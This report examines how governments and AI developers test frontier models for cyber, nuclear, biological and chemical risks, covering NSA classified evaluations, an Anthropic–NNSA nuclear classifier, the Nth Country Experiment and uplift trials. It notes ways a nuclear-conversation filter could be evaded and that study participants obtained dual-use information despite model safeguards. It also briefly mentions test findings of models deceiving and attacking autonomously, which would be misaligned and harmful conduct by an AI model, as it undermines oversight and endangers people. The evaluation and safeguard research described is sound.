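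The move might well make testing faster. But the people in charge of testing would also work under the advisers who help decide what the government does about a model, which could make it harder for them to deliver unwelcome results. In the same month, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of coordinating AI policy. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton already oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

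### Models the government has held back

The order rules out mandatory approval under its own framework, but the government can use other powers to restrict access to models. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

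The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. Yicai reported that officials vetted users of the model, GPT-5.6, one by one. OpenAI released it to the public in July.

In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in Axios that such interventions went further than the public knew. The NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than it had disclosed and occasionally slowing them down, and the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime. The article doesn't name the models or explain the decisions, so they may include the Anthropic and OpenAI cases from June.

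If officials have rejected models, the system is less voluntary than the order suggests. A company may be legally free to ignore an NSA request, but developers saw what happened to Anthropic in June. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides a model is a security risk.

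### Reasons for secrecy and objections to it

The main argument for a classified benchmark is that a public one would help attackers. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) is very critical of the order but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Intelligence officials also fear theft. Recent AI work on encryption led the government to ask companies for a pause, and one of the officials' worries is that China could steal the results. VandeHei, who thinks the NSA's intervention in that case was sensible, argues that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the best models in this way.

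These are good reasons to keep the test questions and detailed results secret. They are weaker reasons to keep the threshold secret. A developer might aim just below the threshold if it were published in full, but companies could learn what to expect from a general description that reveals no exploits. The reasons hardly apply to the framework, which the government has not classified and has already shown to several companies. VandeHei could not find a clear explanation for keeping the rejections quiet.

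Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, mainly objects that outsiders can't check the NSA's decisions. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give congressional auditors a role, and nobody outside can get the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. By contrast, regulators who approve drugs or set vehicle safety rules publish at least some of their criteria and leave records that courts and experts can examine. Hickok also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

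Secrecy can keep results from defenders as well. Many of the people who protect banks, power companies and hospitals from hackers have no clearance, and some of the engineers who build the models don't either. The order addresses this by giving some of these organisations early access to the models so they can test their own systems. That helps the organisations the government selects, but the rest still don't know what the NSA has found.

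Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) recounts a June incident that shows how secret results can confuse the public. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. *The Economist* repeated the remark, and it spread widely online. The magazine's defence editor later posted that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood and the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Readers had no published report against which to check Warner's recollection or the anonymous official's correction.

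### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While renegotiating a contract with Anthropic in early 2026, the Defense Department wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a supplier's products out of defence work. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

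The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the dispute could have cut the government's main classified tester off from one of the most capable models. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos despite the blacklist, and a second *Scoop* from Axios (2026) described White House plans to let other agencies bypass the designation. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles personally approved the NSA's arrangement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which cites The New York Times.

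One reason was that intelligence agencies apparently didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, but Mythos could run on older chips. It was therefore supposedly the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks. An agency that wants to test every frontier model in isolation needs up-to-date computers in its secure buildings.

The June memorandum on national security AI made such exceptions easier to justify. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads can waive this requirement for up to a year, for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements", and must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days. An agency could therefore keep testing a blacklisted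 company's model, but it would have to renew the waiver when it expired.

The dispute doesn't seem to have stopped the Commerce Department's testing either, as Anthropic's agreement with CAISI was separate from its military contract. Some NSA analysts did lose access to Mythos 5 in June, but because of the department's new export controls rather than the dispute. The agency's red teams lost Mythos too, because their permission to use it came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for security researchers.

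Those teams lost a tool for attacking the government's own networks to find weaknesses. The reports don't indicate that the NSA had to abandon an evaluation of Mythos itself. But an agency needs access to a model for either purpose, and in this case one part of the government took that access away from another.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute publishes more than its American counterpart. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily, often before release, and it has no power to block a product.

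When the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the wider national security community. That community includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

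Axios reported in April 2026 that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the institute, whereas the NSA obtained the model for itself. Having a single civilian office deal with the companies avoids some of Washington's confusion over who is in charge, but companies that give the institute a model may in effect be giving it to the intelligence services.

In early 2024 the institute announced that it would keep the details of its methods confidential, to prevent manipulation, and publish only a selection of results without sensitive or proprietary information. That May it published scores for five models, which it identified only by colours such as Red and Purple. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combined results from more than 30 models and showed that success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to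 50%. The institute has also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so other researchers can build similar tests with their own questions.

The British institute was still publishing in the summer of 2026, when CAISI had reportedly been told to stop. According to Yicai, it warned shortly before the August meeting at the White House that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks in its tests. Close ties to the security services evidently don't prevent an institute from publishing general findings. Its combined scores show governments and researchers how fast the risk is growing, but a hospital choosing between two AI products can't use them to tell which is safer.

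## Testing AI for help with nuclear weapons

Only people with security clearances can fully test whether a model helps with nuclear weapons. The facts that determine whether a warhead works are Restricted Data. Textbooks leave them out, and the specialists who know them may not discuss them with an evaluator who has no clearance.

### Why the examiner needs a clearance

Testers without security clearance can measure how well a model answers questions about open physics and how readily it discusses bombs, but not whether its answers about the secret parts of a weapon design are correct. If a model confidently gave one measurement from a design, an uncleared physicist could judge whether the number was plausible, but only someone who knew the real figure could confirm it. OpenAI ran into this limit when it tested its o1 model without classified information.

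If a model answers a question about nuclear weapons with the right number, the reply may itself be Restricted Data, even if the model learned only from public sources. Testers therefore need a computer approved for classified information before they ask the question. Their grades are also sensitive, because marking a reply "correct" confirms a secret, and a long list of replies marked "wrong" narrows down the right answer. A company's uncleared staff may never learn which questions its model got right, whereas in most fields they could study its mistakes question by question.

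Zhang and Henderson point out that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer whose model they suspected of disclosing nuclear secrets. States may have less power to act than the federal government. A failed 2024 California bill would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped create, but Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act might have overridden the nuclear part. In practice, the best-known testing has been voluntary.

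### Red-teaming in a Top Secret cloud

Anthropic and the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, began working together in April 2024. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looking for ways to make them give out dangerous information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the pilot was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, which runs classified clouds. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment, although Microsoft also put GPT-4 on its Top Secret cloud in 2024.

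Bringing the model to the experts solves the marking problem, because the questions, replies and marks can all stay within the government, but the public learns very little. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, though it told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Outsiders therefore don't know whether either model gave the NNSA's testers any real uplift. Anthropic and the NNSA went on to build a filter for nuclear conversations, which may have been a response to something worrying in the tests or a precaution that a cautious company would have taken anyway.

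### A filter built without exchanging secrets

After about a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA started work on a classifier, an AI system that in this case labels conversations about nuclear subjects as either worrying or benign. Anthropic announced it in August 2025. The company said the technical work was easier than getting around the limits on what each side could share. The NNSA had to protect classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

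Drawing on its red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators for distinguishing possible weapons work from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it, presumably as controlled rather than classified information. Anthropic's staff then used the indicators to build a classifier.

To test the classifier without using real conversations, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some harmful and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and the two repeated the cycle.

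This worked because recognising a worrying question takes less secret knowledge than judging whether an answer is correct. Someone who asks how to shape a bomb's explosives has shown their interest, whether or not the model knows how. An indicator can describe such a request without containing the answer. The list of indicators still needs protection, since anyone who had read it could word their questions to avoid the filter. Anthropic also has to take some indicators on trust, because the agency may be unable to explain why they matter.

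### What the test results can support

The test set contained more than 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

The make-up of the test set follows from these rates. Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed, so:

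overall error rate = share of prompts that were harmful × share of harmful prompts missed

3.8% = share harmful × 5.2%

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful. The published rates all match a set of 231 harmful prompts, 12 of which the classifier missed, and 85 benign ones. The real counts may differ slightly, but they can't be far off unless the set was much larger than 300 prompts.

The classifier caught 219 of 231 harmful prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97% for its detection rate. It probably misses between one in 33 and one in 11 harmful prompts of this kind.

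The classifier raised no false alarms on 85 benign prompts, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.5%. At that rate, the classifier would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 85 prompts right (0.965^85 ≈ 0.05).

That matters because real attempts are rare. Suppose that, out of 10 million conversations, 10,000 touch on nuclear subjects and 10 of those come from people who want help with a weapon. The classifier would probably catch nine or ten. At a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, it would also flag about 350 innocent nuclear conversations, so about 97% of its flags would be false. If the same rate applied to all 10 million conversations, it would raise about 350,000 false alarms.

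| False-alarm rate | Benign prompts, with no errors, needed to rule out a higher rate | False alarms in 10,000 nuclear conversations | False alarms in 10 million conversations of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 85 | 350 | 350,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | Fewer than 1 | 100 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for the top row. The benign test prompts were presumably about subjects such as reactors and medical isotopes, which are easier to confuse with weapons work than recipes are. Even so, a few hundred prompts are too few to show that a filter is accurate enough to act on without a further check.

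A confidence interval also accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to both train and test the classifier. If the training and test prompts were very similar, the scores will overstate how well the classifier works on unfamiliar conversations. A spy would also choose their words more carefully than someone writing a clear example of a harmful question, and might spread the work over many innocent-looking conversations.

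### What happened in use

Anthropic experimentally ran the classifier on some of Claude's traffic. The company reported that real conversations were more complex and surprising than the synthetic ones, but that the classifier still performed well. It did not give detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic.

When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about those events. Anthropic caught these errors with a second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations and reviews them together. The added context showed that the users were discussing current affairs. This second check lets the company keep a sensitive first filter without treating every flag as a threat.

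The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were deliberately sending worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. Because they couldn't have tailored their prompts to it, the result is more convincing than a planned demonstration. But Anthropic didn't report how many of the testers' prompts got through, and nobody knows how many genuine attempts the classifier has missed.

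Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those developers could easily adopt the tool. Like other filters, it can protect only models that a company runs on its own servers.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb as both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

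Khlaaf is probably right that the training data contain few real secrets, since Anthropic trains its models largely on public text and has no lawful way to collect Restricted Data. But her conclusion also depends on the assumption that a model can't infer secrets that it was never given.

Anthropic's stated reasons for the project suggest why it would disagree. The company wrote that the physics that runs a reactor also applies to weapons, and that more capable models might provide dangerous technical knowledge. This argument doesn't depend on leaked documents, because it concerns what a model can do with public science. Zhang and Henderson similarly worry that AI systems that can do research on their own might use outside tools to reconstruct nuclear secrets. The assumption has also become harder to defend as models have improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and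 Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports better reasoning on novel mathematical and scientific problems.

The filter might be useful even if Khlaaf is right about the model, because it could still identify people who are trying to build a weapon. But it would then be misleading to present the filter as a way to prevent Claude's users from building one.

### The Nth Country Experiment

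The US government once tested whether people could design a nuclear bomb without any classified information. By the early 1960s, American officials were worried about how many more countries would build nuclear weapons, which they called the "Nth country problem". The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, ran the test with a few capable physicists. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the project from May 1964 to April 1967.

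The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates and knew little about weapons. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team could use open publications, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. According to the National Security Archive (2025), they were asked to produce a "credible" design with a militarily significant yield.

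They received Q clearances only because their own ideas might be Restricted Data. The organisers told them to avoid classified material and let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a weapons expert's facial expression could have revealed that they were on the right track.

The experiment took three years instead of the planned one. The team had a rough design by the end of 1965 and submitted its final draft report in December 1966. Only an examiner with a security clearance could judge the design, as is true of a model's answers today. Dobson and Selden learned whether it would work only after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the report, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

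The result counts heavily against the assumption in Khlaaf's argument, because three people who knew no secret information worked out enough of the science to design a working weapon. They also chose the harder of the two basic designs, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the time noted that a real government might have preferred quick results, so the job may not have needed the full three years.

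The comparison with AI has limits. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and he put these three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. Their success shows that the open literature was enough for very able people with time and computers, but not that Claude 3 Sonnet could have done the same in 2024 or that a user without their training could have followed its advice.

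The report also supports a narrower version of Khlaaf's scepticism. A design on paper is a small part of a weapons programme, and the main expense was making plutonium. According to an estimate in the report, the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million at the prices of the time and need several hundred staff. Frank thought that even stolen blueprints would not easily give someone the understanding that weapons designers gain through practice. A filter on conversations does not restrict access to plutonium, which is still the biggest obstacle.

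### An early uplift study

The Nth Country Experiment showed what people could do without classified help, which is one half of the comparison researchers now call uplift. It had no comparison team with access to secrets, so it could not show how much time or effort the secrets would have saved. It was also a single trial, and even if only one team in 20 could complete the task, a single trial would still succeed 5% of the time.

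A modern version of the Livermore experiment might compare teams of physicists with and without an AI model, and have cleared experts mark both sets of designs. The Livermore result suggests that pass or fail could be a poor measure, since very able teams might pass without the model. The organisers would learn more from how long each team took, or from testing less skilled people. Every good design would also be one more document the government wants to keep secret.

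Livermore's results became secret immediately. Frank told officials at the classified briefings that the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that the team had used only open sources and that it had succeeded. Any further detail was Secret Restricted Data. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) describes how the Energy Department released part of the 1967 report in 1995 but removed the specific conclusions about whether the design was practical. The department also withheld the whole bibliography, although anyone could legally read the publications listed in it. This is another example of the compilation problem, because the list would have shown a bomb-maker which books three successful designers had found useful.

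Burr found it hard to fault this caution while Al-Qaeda was trying to get a bomb. But the National Security Archive thinks the reviewers probably cut too much from a second report, on the briefings, and has appealed. It suspects some of the withheld passages repeat information the government has already released. Nearly 60 years after the experiment ended, outside researchers know its main result but can't check how the team reached it.

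### What later system cards report

Reports on current models tell the public even less about nuclear testing. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 at least confirmed that the NNSA tests existed, but left out the results. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and has no section on nuclear weapons, though it does include experts' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, of how much the model helped them plan chemical and biological attacks.

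The weapons thresholds in the 2026 card also cover only chemical and biological weapons. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The NNSA could be testing newer models in secret, so the change doesn't show that nuclear testing has stopped.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may also have interrupted the work. On 27 February 2026, the administration told every US agency to stop using the company's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Trump gave agencies six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson then told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

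## Testing AI for help with biological and chemical weapons

Most of the science that could help with a biological or chemical weapon is also the science of vaccines, gene therapy and pesticides, so universities teach it and journals publish it. No law makes this science secret from the moment it exists, as the Atomic Energy Act does for warhead designs. Governments classify some relevant information, such as parts of their old weapons programmes and intelligence about other countries, but testers can learn a great deal about a model without it. For example, they can ask a university virologist to mark the model's answers to virology questions.

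The obstacles to building a weapon also differ. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can guard. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out that common equipment and modest resources are enough to produce a biological threat. They see practical skill as one of the main barriers for a novice, so the most informative tests measure whether an AI model can teach it.

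The experts who can write and mark these tests mostly work at universities, companies and nonprofits, and they rarely hold security clearances, so a classified test would exclude most of them. The government also can't classify questions that a private team wrote with its own money. Export controls and pathogen security rules still apply, but otherwise the people who run a study decide what to withhold.

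### The H5N1 papers

A decade before anyone tested chatbots for weapons knowledge, biologists argued about whether to publish only part of a dangerous finding. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

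The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. In December 2011 it asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the general findings but remove the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board couldn't compel the journals, but they were willing to consider the request if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, for example to spot dangerous changes in viruses from poultry farms.

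The government had no such system. Somebody would have had to decide which flu laboratories around the world qualified, send them the details and prevent leaks. Export law made this harder. The American exemption for published information doesn't cover a private annex, so sharing the details with a foreign laboratory might have required a licence that full publication did not. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended largely by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

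The board reversed itself in March after seeing revised manuscripts, which made it clearer that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. It voted for full publication of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The Dutch government considered sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal an export of controlled technology. He applied for a licence under protest and received it in April 2012. His employer then challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch district court sided with the government in 2013, rejecting the argument that the work was exempt as basic scientific research. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence.

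The journals never printed the redacted versions, so nobody knows whether the cuts would have kept the method from an attacker. Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in September 2011, so anyone who heard about it knew that airborne spread was possible. The lesson is that a team should arrange access to the sensitive part before it publishes the rest. Some AI researchers now do this, including the Microsoft-led team that deposited its toxin data with IBBIS.

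### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which follows a similar plan, measures the practical knowledge a virologist uses when an experiment goes wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing catastrophic pandemics, developed it with other researchers. SecureBio shares the questions only with vetted parties, including AI developers, but the scores are public. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The report describes a set of 279 questions, 172 of which need images.

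The best model in the original 2025 study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. In their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) caution that such scores do not show that a model can help with a whole experiment.

The scoring also exaggerates the gap. Each question has between 4 and 10 statements, and a person or model must identify every correct one to get any credit. Suppose a question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the errors are independent, the virologist gets the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74^5). A model that judges each statement correctly 85% of the time gets it right 44% of the time. The model's score is twice as high, although the model is only 11 percentage points more accurate on each statement.

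Because the questions are private, outsiders can't easily check how developers use them. The Beam report covers only the 107 questions without images. Anthropic recently updated its version of the test for newer models and judged the two versions equivalent. Both choices are reasonable, but readers can't tell how much they affect the scores.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published their test questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, arguing that private tests were holding back research on making models safer. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop. Its first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a later version has 3,668. The questions cover knowledge that is close to the most hazardous information or a step towards it.

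The team removed every question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set for compliance with export controls. The team held back 122 biology questions. A low score on the published set suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score is harder to interpret because the model may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan.

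Li and colleagues also used WMDP to test "unlearning", which means removing knowledge from a model. Their method cut one small model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology. Dangerous knowledge in biology overlaps heavily with what students learn, which makes it hard to remove from a model and would make it hard to classify.

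The newest of these tests, DualChem, covers chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, released it on 28 October 2026 as the first benchmark from the company's research agreement with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. Experts selected the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The questions concern work with both legitimate and harmful uses, whereas earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests.

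Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dual-use, which surprised Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, more than any other finding. They were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. This is more worrying than the accuracy, because a chemist would want a model to answer most dual-use questions but still distinguish the risky ones.

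Scale keeps the data private so that developers can't train their models on it. This also protects the public, but a reader can't tell how many of the 600 questions would be dangerous to print. The accuracy figures alone don't measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to make a weapon.

### Trials on screen

Early trials found little evidence of uplift from AI. Chan and colleagues report that a 2024 OpenAI study of 100 participants found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4, and that a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

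Newer models have done better. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems, including the VCT. Ten people without scientific training alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds mostly did one long task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that allowed the comparison.

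The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. Novices may not know which of a model's answers to trust, so they can score low even with a very capable model. About 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues gave each question set a code name and withheld most of the answer keys from the staff who collected the data. These precautions were meant to prevent cheating, but they resemble the need-to-know rule in classified work. The paper names the question sets and reports the results without publishing the private questions.

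### Trials in the laboratory

OpenAI (2024) announced in July 2024 that it would work with Los Alamos National Laboratory to test whether its models could help people do real laboratory work. Both experts and novices would do a safe task as a proxy for more dangerous ones. They would be able to show their equipment to GPT-4o through a camera and talk to it.

The study that Romero-Severson and colleagues published in December 2025 was smaller, with ten participants and no expert group. All ten were Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience. Volunteers in the preparatory work had found the video and voice features distracting, and the model's instructions repeatedly referred to pressing red buttons that didn't exist. The final version therefore used text and a different model, o1. Participants had to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein related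 to insulin.

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks the participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks.

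| Trial and result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos: finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Los Alamos: laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Active Site: completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Active Site: grew cells successfully | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) |

The Los Alamos result is compatible with AI making no difference. Even if the seven people who finished would have finished with or without AI, a random split would put at least four of them in the AI group half the time. Staff also gave hints to people who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and think such trials should focus on how people use AI and where they go wrong.

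In the Active Site trial, AI did not help more people finish the central tasks, but so few finished that the result is weak evidence. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate from all the tasks combined that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That is much smaller than the fourfold gain on screen-based tasks, although both studies used models from about the same time. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

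Neither laboratory study needed much secrecy. The Los Alamos paper reports every participant's results, even though the laboratory mainly works on nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) mentions the joint evaluations but not their results. Active Site published its analysis plan and code, but its data statement does not list the participants' conversations with the models.

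An advisory board of ten biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the Active Site trial and approved publication. One of them represented the Frontier Model Forum, a funder of the trial whose member companies made the models. If the results had been alarming, the same people might have had both safety and commercial reasons to hold them back. However, Active Site had registered the trial and its main measure in advance, so outsiders would have noticed if the results had never appeared.

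### From the stand-in to the threat

Both laboratory trials used harmless stand-ins because letting novices handle a dangerous pathogen would be irresponsible. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a stand-in task must be safe even when participants make mistakes, so harmless ingredients are not enough if someone could combine them into something hazardous. The task should also resemble what an attacker would do and be hard enough that few people can finish it without AI. The Los Alamos task was not hard enough, since three of the five people without AI completed it.

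Making a stand-in task safer can make it less realistic. Active Site used unrelated materials for its tasks so that their products could not form a single dangerous process. It also supplied the laboratory and most of the materials, whereas an attacker would have to find these and make the steps work together. Testing cell growth alone would have led researchers to greatly overestimate how many people could do the whole job, because about 69% of the AI group managed to grow cells but only 5% completed all three central tasks.

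WMDP offers a rare direct check of whether less sensitive questions can stand in for more sensitive ones of the same kind. Li and colleagues compared two models' scores on the published biology questions with their scores on the 122 sensitive ones, and found them similar both before and after unlearning. This supports the substitution, but with only 122 questions, a score of about 65% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. It also does not show whether a good score on questions predicts success in a laboratory.

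Testing with a harmless stand-in can understate or overstate how much a model would help with a dangerous procedure. Common procedures have plenty of instructions and videos online, which help the people without AI. For a rarer and more dangerous procedure, the internet might be less useful, so a model could add more. But the model might also have less information about that procedure, particularly if its developer had filtered the subject out of its training data. Models are also unlikely to refuse a harmless task. Active Site's models had their safety classifiers switched off, so its results are little evidence of how well the safeguards on a commercial product would work.

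The participants are also stand-ins, and most in the Active Site trial were undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Novices may also need less manual skill in future. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA using instructions written by an AI model. They also cite an analysis that considers the difficulty of hands-on work overstated and finds that current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA.

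Laboratory trials are too slow to repeat for every new model. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large ones, finding exactly which steps AI helps with, and turning those steps into tests that researchers can give to each new model. Researchers could also use the trials to check whether success on an easy stand-in task predicts success on a harder, more realistic one.

### Reading a system card with the methods removed

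Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to create a new weapon.

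The company treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1, though it says it can't be fully confident either way. As a similar precaution, OpenAI treats its August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A company that assumes a model is dangerous can apply strict safeguards without having to publish sensitive evidence for the decision, but it then has less reason to pay for a trial that would measure the danger.

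Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The evidence matters more here because it is the company's reason for not treating the model as more dangerous. Experts in biology and chemistry worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and no expert gave it a 4.

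The card includes the full rating scale but omits the scenarios, so readers can see what a 2 means but can't judge whether another expert would have given the same score. For example, two of the three chemists gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. The median is 3 and the mean is 2. Without the transcripts, readers can't tell whether the third chemist set a harder problem, used the model badly or had higher standards.

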